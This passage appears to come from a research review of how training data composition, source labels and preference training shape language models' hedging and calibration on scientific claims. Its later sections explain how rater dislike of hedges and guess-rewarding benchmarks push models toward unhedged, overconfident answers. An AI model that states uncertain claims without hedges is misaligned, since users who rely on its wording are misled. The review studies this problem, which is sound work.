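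The filters shift the balance toward papers. The FineWeb-Edu filter, a small model trained to rate how educational a page is, multiplies the share of academic writing by 3.6 and cuts that of news by about a quarter. After either filter, academic writing slightly exceeds news and press releases on all subjects combined. The filters also favor other kinds of second-hand text, and FineWeb-Edu raises the share of encyclopedia-style articles even more than that of academic writing.

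The DCLM filter selects text that resembles a set of examples, mostly conversations with GPT-4 but also posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain difficult subjects in simple terms. The Olmo 3 developers trained their own filter partly on the same material. Such filters may well score a clear popular account of a study higher than the study itself, but the shares in the table can't show this because they aren't broken down by subject.

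### Counting accounts instead of tokens

Token counts may be the wrong measure for studying hedges, because papers are long and most of a paper describes methods, data and earlier work. In the text collected for Olmo 3, an academic PDF averages about 9,600 tokens and a web page about 840. Academic PDFs make up 10% of the tokens but 1% of the documents. If an average-length paper leads to four average-length web pages, the paper has nearly three times as many tokens as the four pages combined, but four of the five texts that report the finding are second-hand.

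Paywalls can keep a paper out of the training text entirely. The Olmo 3 developers did not bypass them, and *ModernELECTRA* uses only open-access papers. Many news sites have paywalls too, so some second-hand accounts are also missing. But a paywalled paper often has a free abstract, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, lists two collections of abstracts among its sources. A model may therefore learn from the abstract without the discussion section. Discussions had more hedges than abstracts in the papers Varttala studied, so a paywall can remove hedges even when no journalist has rewritten the paper.

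Many sites may reprint the same news story, but developers remove most such copies. Olmo 3's developers started with 38.7 billion web pages at this step and found that 67% were exact duplicates. After they also removed near-duplicates and repeated passages, 9.7 billion pages were left. A story reprinted by fifty sites would be reduced to one copy or a few. But the programs that remove duplicates compare wording, not content, so if ten journalists each write their own story about a paper, all ten stay.

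The programs also ignore a difference of a single hedge. Suppose a website prints a press release almost unchanged but leaves out "may". The two pages are near-duplicates, and the Olmo 3 developers kept whichever page in such a group had been collected most recently, so the hedge survives only if the press release was collected after the website's copy. Some developers skip this step. *OPEN-1B* combines two filtered web collections without removing the overlap, so a page that passed both filters can appear twice.

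Developers also repeat text they consider valuable. The Olmo 3 developers used each arXiv paper in their training data about 2.4 times on average. Wettig and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on different mixes of text and used the results to predict which mix would produce the best score on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects. The predicted mix had six times as much academic writing as the original corpus and half as much news. A developer who wants high exam scores therefore has a reason to favor papers, regardless of how they affect the model's hedging.

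Popular science may also get extra weight. For web pages, the Olmo 3 developers increased the share of science by topic, without distinguishing formats, so they could have added popular science along with research. They also repeated some pages up to seven times, choosing those that scored highest on their quality filter. A readable magazine article about a new drug could therefore appear seven times in the training text, while the paper it describes appeared once or, if it was behind a paywall, not at all.

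### Text rewritten by models

A growing part of the training text is synthetic, meaning that it comes from language models rather than from papers or journalists. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens used for K2-Horizon are synthetic. Much of this is mathematics and code, but developers also have models reword ordinary web pages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) includes synthetic versions of pages that had already passed its filters, and the German-English model uses web text that other models have rephrased or turned into questions and answers.

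If the original page was a news story, the reworded page is a third-hand account. The Olmo 3 developers used GPT-4o mini to turn discussions from academic forums on Reddit into multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of a second, much smaller stage of training. A multiple-choice question needs one right answer, so a tentative claim could easily be restated as fact. The studies of journalists and press officers would not detect a hedge lost at this point.

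Developers test rewritten text mainly for its effect on benchmark scores. The Olmo 3 developers rejected four of the five kinds of rewritten web text they took from Nvidia because models did worse with them than with ordinary pages. Such tests can detect text that teaches a model fewer right answers, but they aren't designed to detect whether rewriting removed a hedge such as "may".

### No count of hedges by source

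These figures measure how much text there is of each kind, but not how certain the text sounds. Nobody appears to have published a count of hedges in scientific claims, or a measurement of claim strength, across the sources of a training corpus.

The closest thing to a measurement of this share is a word count by Ulmer and colleagues. They searched public collections of news, books, Reddit comments, arXiv papers and other text for words that express certainty or doubt, and found that their use varied by type of text. They also counted percentages and found that 100% was unusually common in newspapers, often in quotations from people who said they were completely certain, while 50% was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in arXiv papers.

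These counts make it plausible that tone differs by source in a model's training text. But they cover every subject, so "100% certain" in a newspaper may refer to an election. Ulmer and colleagues also did not compare versions of the same finding, so their counts can't show whether a story about a study is less hedged than the study itself.

Researchers could fill much of this gap with existing tools. Wettig and colleagues have released their corpus with topic and format labels, so researchers could select news stories, blogs and academic pages about health and run Pei and Jurgens's certainty model on a sample of each. Claim strength would be harder to measure, because it requires matching each account with its paper.

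### A worked example

Without such a study, the best available numbers come from Sumner and colleagues' comparison of papers, press releases and news. The following calculation is an illustration using their figures for causal claims, which come from British health research that received news coverage. It is not an estimate for any real corpus.

In their sample, 33% of press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper. News stories did so 81% of the time after such a release and 18% of the time after any other. The expected share of exaggerated stories is therefore

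$$0.33 \times 0.81 + 0.67 \times 0.18 \approx 0.388,$$

or about 39%, which matches the share they observed. Releases that received coverage led to an average of 2.75 stories each (261 stories from 95 releases). The average was almost the same for exaggerated releases (2.7) as for the others (2.8), so one figure will do for both.

Now suppose that a corpus contains the paper, its press release and all the stories, and count each text as one mention of the finding. The paper can't exaggerate itself, so the share of mentions that are stronger than the paper is

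$$\frac{0.33 + 2.75 \times 0.388}{1 + 1 + 2.75} = \frac{1.40}{4.75} \approx 29\%.$$

The share changes with the contents of the corpus:

| What the corpus contains | Mentions | Exaggerated mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, release and stories | 4.75 | 1.40 | 29% |
| The same without the paper | 3.75 | 1.40 | 37% |
| Paper, release and five copies of each story | 15.75 | 5.66 | 36% |
| Release and five copies of each story, without the paper | 14.75 | 5.66 | 38% |
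| Three copies of the paper, release and stories | 6.75 | 1.40 | 21% |

The last row could describe a developer who uses each paper three times in training. It could also describe a paper that states its main finding in the abstract, the results and the discussion, if each statement counts as a mention.

Leaving the paper out of the corpus or copying the stories raises the share of exaggerated mentions by several percentage points. The share can't exceed 39%, the rate in the stories themselves, unless people copy exaggerated stories more often than accurate ones. Even with thousands of copies of every story, most mentions would be no stronger than the paper.

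The share of exaggerated mentions drops to about 26% if we include Sumner and colleagues' 87 other observational studies, which had a press release but no news coverage. The many papers without a press release would lower it further. For science as a whole, the share of exaggerated mentions from this chain of texts is therefore probably well below 29%. The example best fits studies that made the news, which may also be the ones people are most likely to ask a chatbot about.

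The calculation leaves out blogs, social media and encyclopedias, for which there are no comparable rates. It also measures claim strength, which can rise even when a writer adds a hedge.

### Two separate questions

The worry that models learn overconfidence from popular science combines two claims, that second-hand text outnumbers papers and that it is less hedged. Whether the first is true depends on what is counted. A corpus like the one for Olmo 3 probably contains more academic text than science news by volume. But a study that made the news will usually have more second-hand accounts than first-hand ones, especially if the paper is behind a paywall.

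Second-hand science is not always less cautious than the original papers. Researchers who compared news with abstracts found the news slightly more cautious on average, whereas those who coded main claims by hand often found exaggeration. Replacing popular articles with papers would not necessarily make a training corpus more cautious, since the popular medical articles Varttala studied had more hedges than the papers.

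## What next-word training learns from hedged and unhedged versions

During pretraining, a language model reads the start of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. If a text says "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", the adjustments make "is associated with increased cancer rates" more probable after "Drinking wine" and similar beginnings. If another text says "Drinking wine causes cancer", they make "causes" more probable. The program makes these adjustments without checking whether wine causes cancer.

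### A penalty for predicting the wrong word

The size of each adjustment depends on a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each wording as a single token, and suppose that 40 of 100 texts about wine say "causes" and the other 60 say "is associated with". (These numbers, and the others up to the end of the section on matching the world, are invented.) If the model gives "causes" a probability of $q$, its average penalty is

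$$L(q) = -0.4 \ln q - 0.6 \ln (1-q).$$

| Probability of "causes" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.42 |

The penalty is lowest when the model gives "causes" a probability of 0.4, which is the share of texts that use it. A model that gave "is associated with" a probability of 0.9 would get a higher penalty, even if that were the only wording the evidence justified.

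If a program picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, a model that has copied the mix will write "causes" in about 40% of its answers and "is associated with" in the rest, rather than a compromise such as "may cause". If the program always picks the most probable wording, the less common one disappears, so a modest majority of unhedged texts could lead to a model that never hedges the claim.

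### Mixing papers and popular text

A model can reduce its penalty by recognizing what kind of text it is reading. Suppose half the texts are papers, which state the finding without a hedge 20% of the time, and half are popular articles, which do so 60% of the time. Overall, 40% of the texts are unhedged, so a model that ignores the difference has an average penalty of 0.67, as before. A model that can always tell papers from popular articles has an average penalty of 0.59. Training therefore favors models that use clues such as a methods heading or a reporter's byline.

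Often the clues are inconclusive. The best prediction is then a weighted average over the kinds of text that the prompt might belong to:

$$P(\text{unhedged} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{k} P(k \mid \text{prompt}) \times r_k$$

Here $k$ stands for a kind of text, $P(k \mid \text{prompt})$ is the probability that the prompt belongs to that kind, and $r_k$ is the rate of unhedged wording in it. With the same invented rates:

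| What the prompt suggests | Calculation | Unhedged |
|---|---|---|
| Popular text, nine times in ten | 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% | 56% |
| Either kind equally | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% | 40% |
| A paper, nine times in ten | 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% | 24% |

The formula describes the predictions that minimize the penalty, however the model arrives at them, so it applies even if the model contains no list of kinds of text. The formula is a simplification, because writers of the same kind of text may hedge more about some subjects than others.

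The composition of the corpus affects the first factor. Suppose a prompt's wording is nine times as common in popular text as in papers. If the corpus has equal amounts of both, the odds that the prompt comes from popular text are 9 to 1, and the model leaves out the hedge 56% of the time. With three times as many papers, the odds fall to 9 to 3, but the model still leaves out the hedge 50% of the time. Adding papers makes little difference if the prompt strongly resembles a magazine article.

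The second factor may matter more. If papers and popular text used unhedged wording equally often, it would not matter which the prompt resembled. The example's gap of 40 percentage points is probably far too large for most science news, since Pei and Jurgens found that news versions sounded about as certain as abstracts. Where popular articles have more hedges than papers, as in Varttala's medical sample, a prompt that resembled a magazine article might make a model hedge more.

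### Matching the text and matching the world

A model can be perfectly calibrated at predicting text and still be badly calibrated about science, because a next-word prediction is right if it matches the text. If the model gives "causes" a probability of 56% in contexts where 56% of writers used it, its predictions are perfectly calibrated whether or not the causal claim is true.

Suppose that 30 of 100 associations are causal, and that writers say "causes" 56% of the time whether or not it is true. A model that matches them will make about 56 causal claims, of which only about 17 (30%) will be true, but readers will expect nearly all unhedged claims to be true. Training on more text of the same kind would not help, because it would only make the model's estimate of the 56% more precise.

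Real writers are usually better informed than this. Suppose they say "causes" for 27 of the 30 true causes and 29 of the other 70 associations. They still make 56 causal claims, but now 48% are true. The accuracy of a model's wording therefore depends on the accuracy of the writers' wording.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) is optimistic about this dependence. It argues that each causal sentence in scientific text makes a model more likely to produce similar claims, and that these claims reflect real causes because the writers understand them. The paper does not test this argument, and its example is a textbook passage on coupled oscillators, where the physics is settled. The argument is weaker for a new observational study, because perhaps nobody yet knows whether the association is causal.

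Lost hedges make real models overconfident only if three things are true besides the formula. First, the number of times a claim appears must affect whether a model asserts it, and experiments with invented claims have shown that it does. Second, the model must not discount popular accounts, and the limited evidence suggests that it doesn't favor research reports over newspapers. Third, the model must learn how strongly a claim is worded along with what it is about. This is a reasonable inference from how training works, but the experiments below did not test it with hedged and unhedged versions of the same finding.

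### Claims that appear more often

Models answer questions about causes more accurately when the causal claim is common in their training text. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) studied two models whose training text is public, OLMo-7b-Instruct and BLOOM-7b1. They counted sentences of the form "X causes Y" in the text, then asked the models whether X causes Y and whether Y causes X. In OLMo's training text, "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across the relations they tested, correct causal statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

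They grouped the relations by frequency and compared the groups' average accuracy. On a test with six diagrams of causes, most of them medical, the correlation between frequency and OLMo's accuracy was 0.85. That figure overstates how well frequency predicts any single answer, because averaging hides the variation within each group. The correlation was much weaker on some other tests, and as low as 0.01 for BLOOM on one of them. Well-known causes may also be easier for reasons other than frequency. For example, people write about smoking and cancer so often partly because the evidence is strong.

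To separate frequency from these other influences, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between made-up things with names such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each claim 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into a set of ordinary documents and trained OLMo further on the result. Because the things were made up, the model could learn about them only from the inserted sentences. Average accuracy rose with every increase in frequency.

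They then kept 1,000 correct mentions of each relation and added up to 1,000 sentences that reversed or denied it. The more contradictions they added, the less often the model tended to answer "yes" when asked about the correct relation. The balance of statements for and against a claim therefore affects how consistently a model asserts it.

This is similar to a finding with hedged and unhedged versions, except that "X does not cause Y" contradicts "X causes Y", whereas "X is associated with Y" is compatible with it. Feng and colleagues did not insert any statements of association, so we can't tell whether cautious sentences would have made the model less likely to say "yes".

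Hedged sentences might even make a model more likely to assert the causal claim. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) estimated how simple word statistics affect the answers of 32 models. One shortcut it identified is to answer with whatever appears most often alongside the subject, regardless of the words that connect them. If models treat scientific findings this way, training on "wine is associated with cancer" would strengthen the connection between wine and cancer, as "wine causes cancer" would. Restoring the hedges in the training text might then change how a model words the claim but not whether it says "yes" when asked if wine causes cancer.

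Counting words that appear together is only a rough way to count claims. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) treats such counts as a good substitute for counting mentions of a specific fact, but warns against relying on them for commonsense knowledge. For example, a count of texts that contain both "researching history" and "historian" would miss many texts from which a model could learn what a historian does. A count for "wine" and "cancer" would include irrelevant texts, such as a story about a winemaker who happened to have cancer.

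Models do respond to conditions stated in the prompt. In another test by Feng and colleagues, GPT-4o answered "yes" to 69% of causal questions without context. The figure rose to 92% when the prompt described circumstances that favored the relation and fell to 27% when it described ones that weakened it. GPT-4o had written the circumstances itself, which may have made them easy for it to interpret. The result suggests that a caveat in the prompt can change a model's answer, but it doesn't show that a caveat in the training text would have the same effect.

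### When texts disagree

A model would be less vulnerable to exaggerated news if it learned more from papers whenever the two conflicted. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn more from some writing styles than others. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, including different birth dates, birthplaces and employers. They put one set into texts in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other into texts in a second style, such as a novel's. They then trained Meta's LLaMA2-7B on both sets and checked which one it assigned a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference.

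| Styles compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |
| Good spelling or poor spelling | 59.5% |

The model favored formal styles over casual ones, but only moderately. The results were similar when the test sentences read like a novel, so similarity to the test's style does not fully explain the preference. Larger models favored newspapers over social media more strongly than smaller models did.

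The model showed practically no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. If this also holds for real texts, a model would not correct a journalist's exaggeration just because the scientific paper is more cautious. But the texts in this test were imitations of the two styles, written with the help of GPT-4, and they disagreed about matters such as birth dates, for which a newspaper is not obviously a worse source than a scientific report. The result might be different for claims about causes, on which a scientific paper has more authority.

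Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that models learn to favor styles that usually agree with the rest of their training text. To test this, they attributed facts to two groups of made-up newspapers and added more texts that supported one group than the other. The model came to prefer the better-supported group, even when the facts were about people for whom both groups had equal support. The researchers also reversed the model's preference for newspapers over novels by making the novels' facts agree with nine times as many other texts.

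A claim can agree with most other texts and still be inaccurate. Suppose ten websites say that wine causes cancer, while the original paper reports only an association. If the model treats these as conflicting, and such cases are common, it might learn to give less weight to text that reads like the paper. This goes beyond what the experiment showed, because a causal claim and a reported association don't contradict each other the way two different birthplaces do.

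An earlier experiment found that models can learn which source to trust even when only a random tag identifies it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on statements about who each alias stood for, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did.

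The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, this time without any answers. Its answers to later questions showed that it made more use of the statements with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and larger in bigger models. However, when the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why.

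"Reliable" in this experiment means useful for predicting other training text. A website that repeats popular exaggerations could be reliable in this sense if enough other websites repeat them too.

### Telling the model where a text comes from

In ordinary pretraining, the model has to infer a text's source from its wording and content. Some researchers have instead put a source label before each document, which lets them test whether knowing the source changes what a model learns. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, as the label for the first 90% of training. They left the labels out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

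A model trained with labels on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% across ten tests. A model trained without labels averaged 55.7% with the same number of tokens, and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so the size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain.

Naming a website in the prompt also changed the model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model got 60.9% of the questions right when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The questions were the same, so the difference came from the kind of text the prompt suggested. This supports one part of the mixture formula, although the test measured correct answers, not hedges.

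Replacing each website's name with a random string during training produced the same average score. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help mainly by showing which documents belong together. This suggests that a model could learn the hedging habits of a particular journal or news site without any information about its reputation.

Other researchers had less success. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the benefit of labeling the first 90% of training, perhaps because they used different data and tests. They did find that labels helped if they were spread evenly through training, but only full web addresses sped up learning. Labels for quality, or for topic and format, did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, later found that more detailed versions of those labels worked as well. The scores below are averages over nine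 tests for models trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality, in three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality, on a finer scale | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3% |

These improvements are at most one percentage point. However, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also found that models trained with labels for quality or for topic and format represented a document's topic more clearly in their internal activity, even when the label was blank. So labels can change what a model learns about a text as well as how fast it learns.

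The benefits of source labels may not extend to short questions. In the experiments by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, web addresses made a clear difference only when the prompt included five worked examples. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that models trained with labels were worse than ordinary models at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short prompt. With longer prompts, the two kinds of model did about equally well. Many questions to chatbots are short, so source labels could make a model worse at recognizing whether a question calls for the style of a paper or a magazine.

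The labels for topic and format come from the classification by Wettig and colleagues, which has separate categories for academic writing and news articles. Although these labels did not speed up training, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that they were good at steering what a model wrote. They also amplified the effect of a label with this formula:

$$P_{\text{guided}}(x) \propto P(x \mid \text{no label}) \times \left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{label})}{P(x \mid \text{no label})}\right)^{\gamma}$$

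If $\gamma$ is 0, the label has no effect, and if it is 1, the model follows the label normally. Values above 1 exaggerate the label's effect. For example, using invented rates again, if the model writes an unhedged claim 40% of the time without a label and 20% with the label for academic writing, a $\gamma$ of 1.5, the value the researchers mostly used, lowers the rate to about 13%. The model would then hedge more than the papers it learned from. The researchers note that these probabilities no longer faithfully represent the model's uncertainty, so the extra caution would not be a sign of better calibration.

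These experiments don't show whether the academic label makes a model hedge more. The researchers could test this by asking their model to describe the same findings under the academic and news labels, then comparing the claim strength and certainty of the descriptions.

### Adding certainty or doubt to the prompt

If hedges in training text affect more than a model's style, adding one to a prompt might also change the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2023, mainly on GPT-3. After each quiz question, they added one of 50 phrases, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Maybe it's", and let the model complete the answer. Across four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 40% after confident phrases and 47% after tentative ones.

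Phrases that take the truth of the answer for granted lowered accuracy the most. GPT-3 named the right capital city only 14% of the time after "We realize it's", but made no mistakes on the same questions after many other phrases. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which got 79% of one set of questions right after confident phrases and 82% after tentative ones.

Stated percentages were not reliable either. GPT-3 answered 57% of the questions in one set correctly after the phrase "I'm 90% sure it's". Accuracy usually dropped when the stated certainty was 100%. Zhou and colleagues looked at 100 examples of "100%" in forum posts and found only three that expressed complete certainty. People more often used it in phrases such as "I'm not 100% sure".

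To explain why confident phrases did damage, they counted similar ones in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums included in a widely used training corpus. Confident phrases appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while tentative phrases were more common in answers. A model that had learned this pattern might treat "I'm certain it's" as a sign that the text came from somebody who didn't know the answer. In the mixture formula, the phrase would raise the probability of that kind of text.

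Their detailed counts make this explanation less convincing:

| Uses per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| Six other confident phrases | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| Four other tentative phrases | 60.1 | 133.5 |

With "I know" excluded, confident phrases were about equally common in questions and answers. People asking for help often have to explain what they already know, so their use of "I know" is weak evidence of how they would use "I'm certain it's". The experiment's 50 phrases included "We know it's" but not "I know". Tentative phrases were about twice as common in answers as in questions, whether or not "I think" is counted, so that pattern is more robust.

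*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) measured models' confidence as well as their accuracy. The researchers gave models several versions of a sentence, each with a different answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They used the probability of each sentence to calculate the model's confidence in each answer, then compared that confidence with how often the model was right. Most models were overconfident. The researchers then repeated the test with an extra word, as in "Balach Marri possibly died in Afghanistan".

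Adding "possibly" improved calibration more consistently than adding explicit statements such as "I'm 0% confident that". Kissling and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble interpreting such statements because they are rarer in training text, but the researchers did not count how often the phrases occur.

Some of the improvement from adding "possibly" may come from changing the sentence at all, rather than from the doubt the word expresses. Adding "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in two models that had been further trained to follow instructions, although the word should have increased it. Rewording had a larger effect elsewhere in the study. When the researchers averaged a model's confidence over five versions of each sentence, calibration error fell from 0.114 to 0.034 for Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models they tested.

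Both studies added hedges to the prompt after training was over. They found that hedges can change a model's answers or its confidence, sometimes in unexpected ways, but neither study shows how a model would differ if its training text had contained more hedges.

### Testing hedges directly

Researchers could test that by adapting the experiment with made-up causes. They could describe each invented finding as an association in texts that read like papers and as a cause in texts that read like news, then vary the number of each kind of text to check whether the model's wording follows the mixture formula. They would also need to ask the model directly whether X causes Y, in case it learns to write "is associated with" but still answers "yes".

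Some findings should appear only as associations, to test whether a model infers a cause that the text doesn't state. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) uses a similar design. It trains models on text that describes invented events without stating which caused which, for example by giving only their order in time, and then asks the models about causes. If models infer causes from some statements of association, as Gershman and Ullman found people do, they could still give overconfident answers about causes even if the training text kept every hedge.

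Such an experiment would also have to follow the model beyond pretraining. Developers then train chatbots using human ratings of their answers, which could strengthen or reverse any hedging habits the model learned from pretraining text.

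## How training on human preferences changes expressed certainty

A model fresh from pretraining continues a text instead of responding to it, so it may follow a user's question with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then on people's ratings of its own answers. This later training, called post-training, is the main alternative to popular science as an explanation for overconfident wording. If it is the cause, a model could learn scientists' hedges during pretraining and lose them afterward because raters didn't like them.

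### From ratings to rewards

In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

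Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be

$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{before}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{r/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the scores change the chatbot.

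Suppose that two answers are identical except that one begins with "I think", and that raters choose the hedged one 45% of the time. The scores then differ by only 0.2. If the chatbot originally wrote both versions equally often, training has this effect (the numbers are invented):

| $\beta$ | Hedged answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 2% |

If the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak, raters' slight dislike of hedges almost eliminates them. Real training is less predictable, and raters care about other things too. If they could always spot wrong answers and punished confident mistakes most, the same process would teach a chatbot to hedge when it was likely to be wrong. But raters often can't check an answer, and then they may judge it by how it sounds.

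### Confident answers in 2023

The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from models that companies have long since replaced. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. They used 49 different prompts, which made 125,244 queries. One prompt was the standard exam prompt, eight asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 40 asked the model to express its certainty. The researchers compiled 76 boosters and 105 hedges from the answers and searched for them automatically.

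With the ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. Across the other 48 prompts, an average of 20% of answers expressed certainty with a booster and 14% expressed doubt with a hedge. The wording was somewhat informative, but answers with a booster were still wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers with a hedge and an expected 75% for random guessing.

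That error rate mostly describes models that had been told to express their certainty. Without such a prompt, the models usually answered without saying how certain they were, so the rate doesn't measure how often people in 2023 came across a false answer that began with "I'm certain".

### Before and after human ratings

To find out where the boosters came from, Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: one that was only pretrained, one also trained on example answers, and one trained with RLHF as well. The first two used more hedges than boosters, but the third used more boosters. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its pretrained and chatbot versions. Its chatbots had learned from both examples and ratings, so that comparison doesn't show which caused the reversal.

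This is evidence against blaming web text alone, because the pretrained models had learned from web text and still preferred hedges. But the GPT-3 comparison has only one model for each stage, and the three may have differed in other ways. A model can also use more hedges without using them in the right places.

The researchers next tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. The model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, responses with boosters 0.82 and responses with hedges −1.86. If the first formula applies to these scores, the model predicts that raters would choose a plain statement over a hedged one more than 99% of the time.

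The raters' choices were much less lopsided. In four datasets used to train the reward model, 4.47% of the preferred texts contained a hedge, compared with 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Training may have turned this small dislike into a large one, but some of the low scores may reflect unfinished answers, because the test responses were openings such as "I think it's", without the name of a city.

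Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favor of certainty. Boosters were also slightly rarer in preferred texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%), so raters seem to have liked answers with neither hedges nor boosters. However, the hedged answers may have been worse. People and models hedge more when they don't know something, so a rater who rejects a hedged answer may be objecting to its vagueness or mistakes rather than to the hedge. Ruling this out would require having raters compare answers that differ only in the hedge.

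The study also didn't train a chatbot on ratings with the bias removed. It is reasonable to infer from the mathematics and the comparison of models that RLHF amplifies a dislike of hedges, but the study didn't measure this effect.

### Plain statements sound certain

A preference for plain statements matters because readers take them as confident. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game with an AI assistant, using questions about obscure capital cities so that players would have to judge by the assistant's wording. Players saw only the beginning of each answer and decided whether to rely on the assistant or look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after boosters such as "I'm certain it's", and also after plain statements such as "The answer is". After hedges, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

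A chatbot can therefore sound overconfident without using boosters. If post-training merely removes "I think" from uncertain answers, users will treat those answers much as if they began with "I'm certain".

In another version of the game, new players saw complete answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether their decision was right. When Marvin used boosters only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, players decided correctly 97% of the time. For a second group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. These players decided correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, although Marvin's wording was completely reliable by then. A third group saw five right answers with unnecessary hedges. They did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%.

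So undeserved confidence did more lasting damage than undeserved doubt. The percentages may not carry over to ordinary chatbot use, because each group had only 25 players and wording was nearly the only clue in the task.

### Calibration before and after

Post-training can also change the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right, but the match was noticeably worse afterward.

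One explanation for the model's good calibration before reinforcement learning is the pretraining penalty, which favors probabilities that match the training text. Reinforcement learning replaces this penalty with a reward for good answers. Rewarding the model for choosing the right option doesn't require it to assign a probability of 70% to answers that are right 70% of the time.

Matching the training text also makes a model well calibrated on exam questions if the text mostly contains the right answers. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model will get some rare facts wrong even if its training text has no errors.

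Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training also reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that models learn from the web. A chatbot may therefore make fewer false claims than the pretrained model but give less indication of which claims are doubtful.

### Tests that reward guessing

The standard tests developers use to compare models add to the pressure from raters. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 100 questions where a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, it will get about ten points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

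They argue that developers who train models to do well on such tests teach them to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, made the same argument when it launched a test that penalizes wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines this explanation with the one about raters, drawing on earlier work for both.

The argument explains why a model would answer instead of declining, but not why it would leave out a hedge. On a multiple-choice test, "It's probably B" gets the same point as "B", so a developer who cared only about test scores would have no reason to remove "probably". A rater who dislikes hedges, however, would prefer the answer without it. Test scores and rater preferences could together produce the usual pattern of guesses stated without hedges.

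### Hedges in current models

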